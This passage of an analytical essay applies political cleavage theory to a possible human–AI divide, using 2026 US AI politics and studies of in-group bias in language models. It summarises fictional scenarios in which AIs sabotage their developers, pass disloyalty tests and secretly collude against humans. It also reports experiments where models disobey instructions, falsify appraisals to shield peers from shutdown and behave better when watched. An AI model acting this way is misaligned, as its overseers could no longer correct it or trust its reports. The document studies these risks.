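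Over the century that Bartolini and Mair studied, voting became more stable, especially in how votes were divided between the left and its opponents, even though many scholars at the time they wrote thought voters' old loyalties were collapsing. According to *Stefano Bartolini & Peter Mair*, Pierre's (1992) review of their book, the unusual period was the calm 1950s, not the 1970s or 1980s. Volatility was lower where parties and unions were strong, and higher when the suffrage or the electoral system changed. Bartolini and Mair's model explained about 45% of the variation in volatility.

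But net changes can hide a lot of switching. If a tenth of voters move from left to right and another tenth move the other way, net volatility is zero. Bartolini and Mair justified their measure partly by a correlation of about 0.5 between net volatility and individual switching, which isn't especially strong. Pierre also complains that they sometimes left out unusual cases without a clear reason.

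Other evidence does show the old loyalties weakening. *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) cites data from 14 countries in which social structure explained about 20% of the variation in voting for the left in the 1960s and about 12% in the 1980s. Even in the 1950s and 1960s, about a third of British manual workers voted Liberal or Conservative. Crulli and Emanuele point to more recent research showing a dramatic rise in electoral volatility, and to falling party membership.

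Their own survey suggests that some old cleavages have lasted better than others. Three-quarters of respondents placed themselves on the workers' side of the conflict with employers, and 74% of those identified with workers as a group. They named social democrats as the most credible party family. On church and state, the most common answer on both sides was that no party was credible.

Defenders of the freezing hypothesis could count these results among its few significant exceptions. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, concluded that Lipset and Rokkan's wording made the hypothesis impossible to test. That seems fair for the hypothesis as a whole, but narrower claims, such as that strong unions reduce volatility, are testable and have some support.

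Hooghe and Marks think a new cleavage has formed on top of the old ones. It divides people who want to defend national ways of life against immigration, foreign trade and rule by the European Union from people who welcome openness. Reforms in the early 1990s made trade and migration easier and moved authority away from national governments. The euro and migration crises later made voters care more about these changes. Mainstream parties mostly kept their old positions, so many voters turned to the radical right or the greens. Marks, Attewell and colleagues (2019), in *A cleavage perspective*, found in European surveys from 2002 to 2016 that voters for these newer parties had more structured party preferences than mainstream voters.

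Crulli and Emanuele found a cultural cleavage of this kind, which also covers gay rights and the environment. But the conflict between skilled and unskilled workers was separate from it, so they rejected the idea of a single cleavage between the winners and losers of globalisation.

Old parties and new cleavages can therefore exist side by side. Hooghe and Marks expect new parties where electoral rules make it easy for them to win seats, and friction inside the existing parties where the rules make it hard.

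### What would hold a human–AI line in place?

AIs have no votes and no party, so something else would have to sustain a lasting line between them and humans. Nobody has had the chance to study what that would be. Plausible candidates include courts, contracts, and the ways developers train and use their models.

Court rulings could entrench a line between companies or one between AIs and humans. If an AI causes damage, a judge may consider only whose AI it was and make that company pay. Many such rulings would tie each AI more closely to its company. A judge could also set a rule for all AIs, for example that no AI may hold money for a client, whoever owns it. That would put all AIs in the same legal position, as the few American state laws against AI personhood already do. Judges tend to follow earlier rulings, so a decision about a chatbot might later govern a system that runs a hospital.

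Contracts could have similar effects. Suppose a bank's standard terms forbid its AIs to message another firm's AIs unless a human can read the messages. If other banks copy these terms, AIs at different banks will not form ties with one another. But if the banks let a panel of AIs settle disputes between their systems, those AIs will share an institution with no human members, which would bring AIs closer to the organisation a cleavage needs.

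Developers probably have the most direct influence, because they can train a model's attitude to other AIs. They could teach a model to treat other AIs as colleagues, to watch them and report bad behaviour, or to judge humans and AIs alike by what they do. One company's policy would shape only its own models, but if all the large developers adopted the same policy, it could shape the line between humans and AIs in general.

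Such an attitude might persist even if nobody reinforced it, because new models learn partly from text that older models wrote. Suppose each generation takes 90% of its attitude to other AIs from such text and the rest from new training. After five generations, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original attitude would remain. If each generation took only half, about 3% would remain. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may change between generations.

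European workers and churchgoers built their own organisations, often against the wishes of governments. In a world of many AIs, humans would at first draw the line between themselves and AIs for both sides, which should make it easier to undo. Developers can retrain a model, a power that party leaders never had over groups such as the Dutch Catholics. Undoing the line would become harder if AIs trained their successors with little supervision or if companies profited from the arrangement. Established parties shaped electoral law to protect themselves, and the owners of AIs would have a similar reason to defend laws that make AIs property.

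But those owners might not stay united. Workers gained seats partly because their opponents distrusted each other, and a state or firm losing to a rival might offer AIs legal rights in return for their help.

Norway's experience suggests that excluding a group can make it more radical. However, Norwegian workers couldn't copy themselves. If every copy of an AI had a vote, a developer could produce a majority overnight. Humans therefore have a reason to deny AIs the vote, even if they accept AIs' complaints as legitimate.

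### How Americans divide over AI

The political divisions over AI in late 2026 are among humans. In the United States, NBC News (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 adults and found that 70% were more worried than excited about AI. A month later, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, gives the answers by party.

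| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Prioritise innovation | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 50% |

Selway's index makes the contrast clearer. It is about 0.88 for party and priorities but only 0.31 for party and opinions of Trump's AI policy, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and leaving out people who weren't sure. Party is a good predictor of what these voters think of the president's record on AI but a poor one of what they want from AI. The 0.88 is high partly because most people in both parties want safety first, so their priorities don't divide them much. Among Republicans, 42% had no opinion on Trump's AI policy, so many of them could still come to support or oppose it.

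The midterm elections in November followed the same pattern. Most voters opposed building a data centre in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, yet they mainly voted for Republicans. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

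No new party played a notable role in the AI debate. The new organisations were mostly super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the two largest. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. It spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many of them had safe seats.

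These groups worked across party lines. Leading the Future has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, and Public First also backed candidates of both parties. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The groups disagree mainly about whether a single federal law should override state AI laws.

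Their fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, was a candidate. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Hooghe and Marks expect this kind of friction within a party in a country where new parties can hardly win seats.

Political spending didn't always win a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, but he then publicly supported state regulations that its donors opposed.

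The parties may be starting to divide over AI, though. In September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, according to a New York Times/Siena poll reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Democrats then won in November after many campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives examples from Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Hooghe and Marks note that an established party can absorb a new issue into an older conflict. Democrats may be doing this by treating AI as part of their quarrel with the very rich.

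The elections are weak evidence that voters have realigned over AI. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that Democrats benefited from a national swing and that their voters were united against Trump but split over the issues that mattered most. For now, people still vote by party, even though opinion on AI mostly cuts across party lines.

None of these groups represented AIs. Both large networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry, so some of the industry's human backers were opposing others. If one party eventually became hostile to AI and the other friendly, the friendly party might support legal rights for AIs simply because the other party opposed them.

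### Would anyone notice a juncture at the time?

The Democratic congressman Greg Casar called the midterm results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". There is a serious case that he is right, although a politician whose party has just won on an issue has reasons to call it historic.

Lipset and Rokkan found that the main differences between party systems appeared before most workers could vote. Workers' parties then had to adapt to alliances that others had made. AIs may be in a similar position, because courts, legislators and developers are settling AIs' legal status and training before AIs can bargain over either. Few of the rules are firm yet. A small number of companies train the most widely used models, so a few decisions could affect a large share of all AIs.

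But people have often misjudged such periods while living through them. Scholars in the 1970s and 1980s thought old loyalties were collapsing, but Bartolini and Mair showed that voting had become more stable over the century. Electoral volatility then rose. In 2017 Hooghe and Marks wrote only that immigration, trade and European integration "may signify" a critical juncture. Eight years later, Crulli and Emanuele found only part of the cleavage they had described.

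Lipset and Rokkan could look back at the Reformation after four centuries and pick out the choices that had lasted. Nobody keeps a list of the times when everything seemed open and little came of it, so we can't tell how often a period like this one proves to be a turning point. Today's AIs may also be so unlike those of 2040 that lawyers and developers will have to start again.

Legislators and developers don't need to know whether a line will last before they act. If they doubt that a rule about AIs will suit later systems, they can give it an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for it again. If the rule lapsed without protest, that would show that the line hadn't frozen. A policy on how models treat other AIs would be good evidence of freezing if it survived several generations of models and a change of owner, after the people who wrote it had left and nobody remembered why they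 wanted it.

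## Would developers and states fight alongside their own AIs?

The law currently ties each AI to its owner, so if two firms or two states came into serious conflict, each would start with its own AIs working for it. The people and AIs on each side would form a developer bloc. Whether it held together would depend on what its AIs wanted, what they could get elsewhere, and whether its humans still gained anything from the bloc's success.

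### What holds a bloc together

An owner controls the machines that its AI runs on, so an AI that turned against its owner would need computing power from somewhere else. Most large data centres belong to other firms and states, and the AI might have to join another bloc to use them.

Developers could also train their models to be loyal to a firm or a country. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, points out that a developer can train a model on a written list of goals without being able to check whether the model has adopted them. A disloyal AI that was waiting for a better opportunity might behave like a loyal one for years.

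Governments can draw firms into a national bloc. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of those two firms signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the pressure. Competition between firms gives a government some power over all of them, even if many of their staff object.

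Competition for customers gives a firm's staff and its AIs a common task, but it also leaves less time to check whether the AIs are loyal. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the leading firm devotes 3% of its computing power to safety, while its two main competitors devote 7% and 9%. The leader's AI is the one that betrays its developer. The percentages are invented, but it is plausible that a firm in a close race would cut back on checks.

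Most of these ties give the AI something to lose by being disloyal. They should be strong while an AI depends on its owner for computing power, and weaker once it could run a data centre without help.

### A bloc with very few people

The humans in a bloc could also lose their role in it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part, but AIs could do their work instead. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AIs that are openly loyal to one leader, small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems, and what they call secret loyalties.

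An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or the public, but someone has trained it to advance their own interests when the chance comes. If that AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might then buy, test and deploy thousands of systems that would all side with an executive at the firm that made them. Classifying those AIs by owner would wrongly put them in the army's bloc.

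A leader who relies on human engineers and soldiers has to share the gains with them. By the coalition arithmetic described earlier, he has much less reason to share once his AIs could win without human help, even if there is no coup. Employees and citizens should therefore be wary of AIs that obey only the person in charge, even when that person is on their side.

In the more hopeful of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the strongest American AI. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with it, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others. This safeguard doesn't protect outsiders from the committee, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely.

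A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that a human who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs (ones with goals their developers didn't intend) to take power themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AIs to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use other humans to control them. But the commenter adds that if AIs did take over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, it would be evidence that alignment was working.

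### The deal in *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* describes two blocs that fail in this way. OpenBrain, a fictional American firm, has an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. Agent-3, an older model from the same lineage, finds and reports signs of the sabotage, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, designed to protect Agent-4's interests instead of the firm's.

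By 2028 the Chinese firm also has a misaligned AI, DeepCent-2. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other's interests "against the humans". Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments give their AIs more factories and more control over weapons.

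In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The new AI pursues a compromise between the two old AIs' goals, though it is supposedly meant to help both nations flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone. Until then, most people would have seen the conflict as one between two developer blocs.

This is a scenario, not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it one of many possible futures. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, which helps to make the story coherent but doesn't establish how probable the deal is.

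In AI 2027's other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, has the goals its developers intended. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leaders only about a public treaty, and their government falls around 2030. The winners are the United States, its AI and the disloyal Chinese AI. This outcome is closer to Barnett's expectation that such conflicts won't divide AIs from humans.

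The follow-up by the AI Futures Project has more firms and more alliances. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with the Chinese AI, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. Over a dozen accept. A loyal American AI, Elara-3, stays with the United States. After a near-war, the three AIs agree to divide space. The Chinese AI gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to look after on behalf of America and its allies.

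The Chinese AI gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more computing power and because the Chinese government, which trusts it, is much stronger than any of the governments hosting Agent-4. So an AI's human allies can improve its position when it bargains with other AIs. That gives even a disloyal AI a reason to keep its bloc together until it has made a deal.

In all of these stories, AIs with the intended goals stay with their humans and the others betray theirs. The similarity only weakly supports the idea, because the stories come from the same group and the follow-up takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, according to its writer. The stories also hardly allow for an AI that is only partly loyal, such as one that would help its country defend itself but refuse to help it attack.

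### What each side has to promise and check

Goldstein argues that shifts in power make promises hard to trust. His argument applies to each of the deals in these scenarios, but the parties have different ways of checking on each other.

| Parties | What they must promise | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | Not to train stronger AIs in secret | Inspect data centres, switch off chips, or fit chips with tamper-resistant monitors |
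| A developer and its AI | The AI, to keep working for the developer when it no longer has to; the developer, not to retrain or delete it | The developer can test the AI and try to read its reasoning; the AI can do little to check the developer |
| The AIs of two rival states | To share the gains and not attack each other later | Design a joint successor and replace both AIs with it in stages |

States have the simplest task, because inspectors can see whether a chip is switched on. *AI 2027* suggests that small-scale cheating might not matter much at first, because a hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. But switching off most chips is extremely costly, and in the story neither government wants to be seen to give in, so both decide to do nothing.

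A developer may find it harder to check its own AI than to check a foreign data centre. In the same story, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests were run. The AI would struggle to trust its developer too, since no court would enforce a promise not to delete it. The contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose would help with the AI's side of the problem.

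The AIs' method in *AI 2027* doesn't require trust. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, 30 of which already run Consensus-1. A country that broke the deal would control only 70 units. It would face the other country's 100 plus its own other 30, which now enforce the treaty. The balance of computing power, which started at 100 to 100, would be 130 to 70 against it and would worsen with every chip replaced.

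Humans could in principle use the same procedure to confirm that the right chips were running the new AI, but they would also need to know what it would do. In the scenarios, the AIs design the new AI, so humans learn its real purpose only if a loyal AI tells them.

The deal therefore assumes that AIs will have learned to give a successor exactly the goals they want. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. If human developers solved it first, they could make their own AIs loyal, and few disloyal AIs would be left to make secret deals. If AIs solved it first and hid the solution, their promises to each other would be more reliable than any promise they made to a human. Who solves it first seems to me to matter more than whether AIs feel any kinship with one another.

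### Would humans act as one side?

In July 2026, people from competing AI firms made a joint request in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from employees of companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

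The letter's signatories ask Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than this request. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign such a letter.

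OpenAI also backed the idea as a company, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute, alongside other labs, to work led by the US government (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently made a similar remark after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

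If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as that headline suggests, each could hold back more safely if governments had tools for checking on all of them. Mowshowitz argues that pacing will require cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that they have to prepare for it.

The letter is decent evidence that people in rival firms can see a common interest. But most of them risked very little by signing it, and it committed no firm to stop anything. The firms' rivalry continued in the same weeks. Willison describes another open letter, in favour of open-weight models, that Anthropic did not sign. In the company's response, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building AI more powerful than America's, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on the output of another developer's model). A few days later he signed the letter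 about pacing. He may well believe in both positions, but together they favour a slowdown that keeps America ahead, which China has little reason to accept.

Governments took small steps in September 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Axios reported, and the American side announced a channel for AI incidents. A few days later, six American firms signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. The incident channel could help if one country's AI escaped and the other mistook its actions for an attack. But neither agreement sets training limits that the other party could verify, which a serious slowdown would need.

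*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo's group, proposes that kind of agreement. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly instead of leaving it to one. Humans would make the deal while they can still check for themselves what they are agreeing to, whereas in *AI 2027* the AIs write the treaty and the humans ratify it.

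### A model of a divided side

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark 2023) presents a mathematical model of why people who face a common threat may fail to unite. In the model, one human movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers rather than replace them, and another wants to prevent such restrictions. The model therefore describes a conflict among humans about AI, though its mathematics could describe other conflicts.

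The first movement has m parts and the second has n parts. The second is s times as strong overall, and each movement divides its strength equally among its parts. They fight a series of battles along a line, one part against one part, until one movement has lost all its ground. The first movement wins each battle with probability 1 / (1 + sm/n), and its chance of winning the whole conflict is

q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)]

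or m / (m + n) when sm/n is exactly 1.

If the opponents are twice as strong as the first movement and have two parts, the movement wins 33% of the time when it is united, 20% when it is in two parts and about 6% when it is in four. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent. A divided movement can do better against a weak one. If the opponents are only half as strong as the movement, it wins 80% of the time in two parts and 76% when united, because the opponents have to beat each part separately.

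Unity has a price in the model. Each member pays a cost now for the larger coalition, and gets a benefit in every later period if the movement wins. A member agrees only if

(total future benefit) × (increase in q) > cost

In the example, going from two parts to one raises q from 20% to 33%, so the benefit has to be at least 7.5 times the cost. Members who care little about the future, or who underestimate how much AI will harm them, may think the benefit is smaller than that. Those who expect to gain from the other side's victory will refuse however low the cost is.

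Overconfidence and despair can both prevent unity. Someone who thinks the opponents are 20 times as strong, rather than twice as strong, will believe that uniting raises the chance of winning only from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Winning would have to be worth about 150 times what she gives up by uniting. Someone who thinks the opponents are very weak also sees no point in uniting, because she expects to win anyway.

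These results depend on strong assumptions. Park and Tegmark assume that the opponents are strong enough that unity always helps, and that any member can veto a larger coalition. In practice, most of a movement can usually go ahead without the few who refuse, so assuming a veto probably makes unity look harder than it is. Park and Tegmark also offer historical examples, such as the British force of 36,000 that defeated 150,000 scattered Italian troops in North Africa in the Second World War. But they chose cases in which a divided side lost, so the examples can't show how often divided sides lose.

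The model also cannot represent a developer bloc, because it places each member on only one side. An engineer may want firms to be able to slow AI down and still hope that her own firm's AI wins if they don't. A government may hold talks on AI safety with a rival while buying AI weapons to use against it.

One could still apply the formula to a fight between humans and AIs, assuming the AIs are twice as strong. United humans would win 33% of the time against AIs divided into two parts and 52% of the time against AIs divided into four, so humans would benefit if firms and states kept their AIs apart. But the rivalry that divides the AIs would probably divide the humans too. If both sides were divided into four parts, humans would win about 6% of the time.

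## Which lines do present AI systems draw?

Park and Tegmark's formula can only be used if one knows in advance who is on each side. Nobody knows this about AIs, but researchers have begun to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, treat others whom they believe to be AIs, humans or members of some other group. Many of the tests come from social psychology experiments, in which people often favour their own group even when a researcher has just invented it.

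### Whom do models agree with?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when several actors posing as participants first gave the same wrong answer, the real participants went along with them about 32% of the time. In a 1990 version of the experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people accepted the wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from another.

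Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks ranged from comparing lines drawn in text characters to science questions and logic puzzles. The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly by itself. They then showed the model the same question again, preceded by lines of text giving the answers of seven other "participants", all of whom chose the same wrong option. They recorded how often the model switched to that option.

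When the models had no information about groups, they switched 13.3% of the time. Soffer and colleagues then labelled the participants in three ways and told the model which group it belonged to. They always used the model's real family but assigned the colours arbitrarily.

| Division | Switched to own group's wrong answer | Switched to other group's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
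| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

The figures for humans (11.8%) and for the model's own family (16.4%) are not statistically distinguishable from 13.3%. The other four are.

In the last column, the human–AI line made the least difference of the three and a meaningless colour made the most. The models discounted the views of other groups, except when the other group was human. This suggests a different conclusion from that of Soffer and colleagues, who emphasise the 17.4% and warn that machines side with machines. That figure is only one point higher than the other two in its column.

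This bears on Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs from different firms might find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. Humans who were wrong persuaded the models 11.8% of the time, while GPT models that were wrong persuaded them 6.9% of the time. The Llama and Qwen models therefore seem to have given more weight to humans than to AIs from another family. The comparison is rough because no run included both humans and GPT models. GPT was also the only outside family, so the models might have been reacting to that name in particular.

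Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the exception. Developers train models to take people seriously, so models may not apply the usual discount to human opinions. Alternatively, models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, in which case the label added no information. Humans rank between fellow AIs and GPT models under either explanation.

The smallest Llama model switched 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and any label made it switch less. Excluding this model raises the models' preference for their own family over the baseline to 4.4 points and makes it statistically clear, while their preference for AIs is 4.6 points. Choosing to exclude an inconvenient result could bias the finding, but ten of the 12 models followed their own family more than the baseline. Models may therefore favor their own family about as strongly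 as they favor AIs.

In Asch's experiment, conformity fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the correct answer. Among models, a dissenter from the majority's own group had no such effect, and one from outside could increase conformity. Averaged over the three divisions, models accepted their own group's wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it was unanimous and 21.4% of the time when one outsider gave the right answer. A human who corrects a group of AIs might therefore push another AI towards their mistake, although this effect was smallest when the outsider was human. The women who made peace between the Antelopes and Lions had relatives on both sides, and a lone human reviewer may have no comparable standing among AIs.

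In all of these runs the models had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning first, most of the group differences disappeared, and only the colours still had a small effect. The models accepted a wrong answer only 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% of the time when it came from their own group, and 5.6% of the time when it came from the other group. Neither of the last two figures is clearly different from the first.

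None of the 12 models is among the leading systems of 2026, but those systems usually reason before they answer, so the second set of results is probably a better guide to them. Reasoning costs money, though, and a firm that turns it off to save on many routine decisions could bring the bias back. Written reasoning may also leave out whatever changed the model's answer.

Describing a participant as "safety-aligned" had a larger effect than any of the three divisions. Models accepted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time from participants described this way and 6.2% of the time from participants described as lacking that credential. The models had no way to check the claim. Anyone who writes an AI's instructions may therefore be able to influence whom it trusts, which is easier than the retraining or court rulings that could entrench a human–AI line.

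Soffer and colleagues think the bias probably comes from the text that models learn from, which is full of people trusting insiders and doubting strangers. A model gains nothing from belonging to Group Blue. If it is only repeating a pattern in that text, this would help explain why the effects are smaller than in humans and why a little reasoning removes them.

### Dividing points between groups

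Agreeing with someone harms nobody, but in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an older test in which favouring one's own group harms the other. They set up 64 agents as students at the same school and split them into two groups at random. Each agent had to divide points between two others by picking one of 13 options. In one version, the options ran from 18 points for one recipient and 6 for the other, through 12 each, to 7 for the first and 18 for the second.

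When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents stayed close to an equal split. When they came from different groups, the average choice was just above the fourth option, which gives 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The agents favoured their own group even when this reduced the total points, though less strongly. In that version, the average choice was slightly more biased than the fifth option, which gives 4 points to the agent's own group and takes 5 from the other. The bias grew over repeated rounds, as agents recorded their reflections and reread them.

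Wang and colleagues then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The favouritism disappeared in all three versions of the task. Average choices were between 6.7 and 7.0, where 7 was the middle option, and the small remaining differences shrank over time.

In this second experiment, every agent was in one group and every human in the other, so the group boundary was also the human–AI line. Cleavage theory would predict more favouritism across such a line than across an arbitrary one, but there was none. One reason for caution is that the instructions cast the agents as students, so they may not have thought of themselves as AIs.

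Wang and colleagues argue that models have learned both a general habit of favouring their own group and a norm of treating humans fairly, and that the norm applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a human. When models were made to believe, falsely, that the humans weren't real, the favouritism returned. This shows that the norm can fail, but it doesn't test how models behave when they are merely unsure whether the humans are real.

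If AIs do much of people's business, it will often be unclear whether a dealing involves a human. A landlord's AI that negotiates with a tenant's AI may treat it as just another program, even though the tenant pays the rent. Humans may do the same, since players in the bargaining experiment described earlier got worse terms when others took them for AIs. A norm that protects humans would then mainly protect those who deal with AIs in person.

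Soffer and colleagues found that AIs slightly favour each other over humans, while Wang and colleagues found no such preference. Both results could be correct, because a model might rate AIs as more often right about science questions and still judge it wrong to take points from people. In both studies, the arbitrary groups mattered more than the difference between AIs and humans.

A preference for AIs could also work through style. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer text written by language models to text by people. Soffer and colleagues cite this result alongside evidence that models recognise and favour their own output. Suppose an employer uses an AI to sort job applications. An applicant who writes her own letter may lose to one who had an AI write his. That is unfair to her, but the winner is human too, and the AI may simply have found his letter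 clearer. If people objected, the conflict would be about AI, between those who use it and those who don't.

### Protecting colleagues from shutdown

The most striking evidence for solidarity among AIs comes from tests in which a model can save another model from being switched off. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight sometimes protected another AI by disobeying their instructions. They did this more often when that AI had cooperated with them in the past, in up to 99% of runs, but sometimes did it even when it had been uncooperative.

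Nobody had told the models to protect other AIs. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said that a model learned about its relationship with the other AI from documents it read while working. Some models also behaved better when they thought people were watching, so supervised trials could give a firm too favourable an impression of them.

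The presence of another AI can also change how a model treats its own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, had four models evaluate themselves when a shutdown was at stake. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The four models didn't all respond alike, and Yang distinguishes models that secretly override the decision, models that openly refuse to take part and models that comply. A firm might prefer open refusal, since people then at least know there is a problem.

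These results look like what Karnofsky's argument would predict. But the model and its peer had the same identity by default in these tests, so one Gemini agent decided what happened to another. Such a test can't show whether the model was protecting a fellow AI or a member of its own lineage. It also can't show whether the model would have done the same for a human.

A replication later in 2026 covered five of the eight models and confirmed the direction of the original results in most cases, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then tested whether four models would protect a human employee who had the same history of cooperation with them and would be fired if the model gave a low score. The models protected the human and the AI at rates that did not differ significantly.

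A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. If a model protects its colleague in about half of the runs, with 50 runs for an AI colleague and 50 for a human one, the margin of error for the difference is about 20 percentage points. A single comparison of that size could miss a moderate preference for AIs. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the original findings mainly to solidarity among AIs.

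The models' behaviour looks more like that of Gluckman's Nuer, who had reasons to spare the in-laws they dealt with. If AIs protect whoever has cooperated with them, people who work with them could gain some protection. This is better evidence for cross-cutting ties than anyone had when the first essays on AI takeover appeared. It is also a problem for employers, who can't control a model that falsifies an appraisal to save a colleague, whether that colleague is a human or an AI. And Coser doubted that overlapping ties would contain a dispute about the basis of a relationship. A dispute about switching AIs off could well become one of that kind.

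In the replication, more reasoning also didn't consistently reduce peer protection. It made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to protect their peers, but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to. When Kimi K2.5 disobeyed, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. So we shouldn't expect greater capability to make AIs uniformly more or less loyal to each other.

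### The Hugging Face incident

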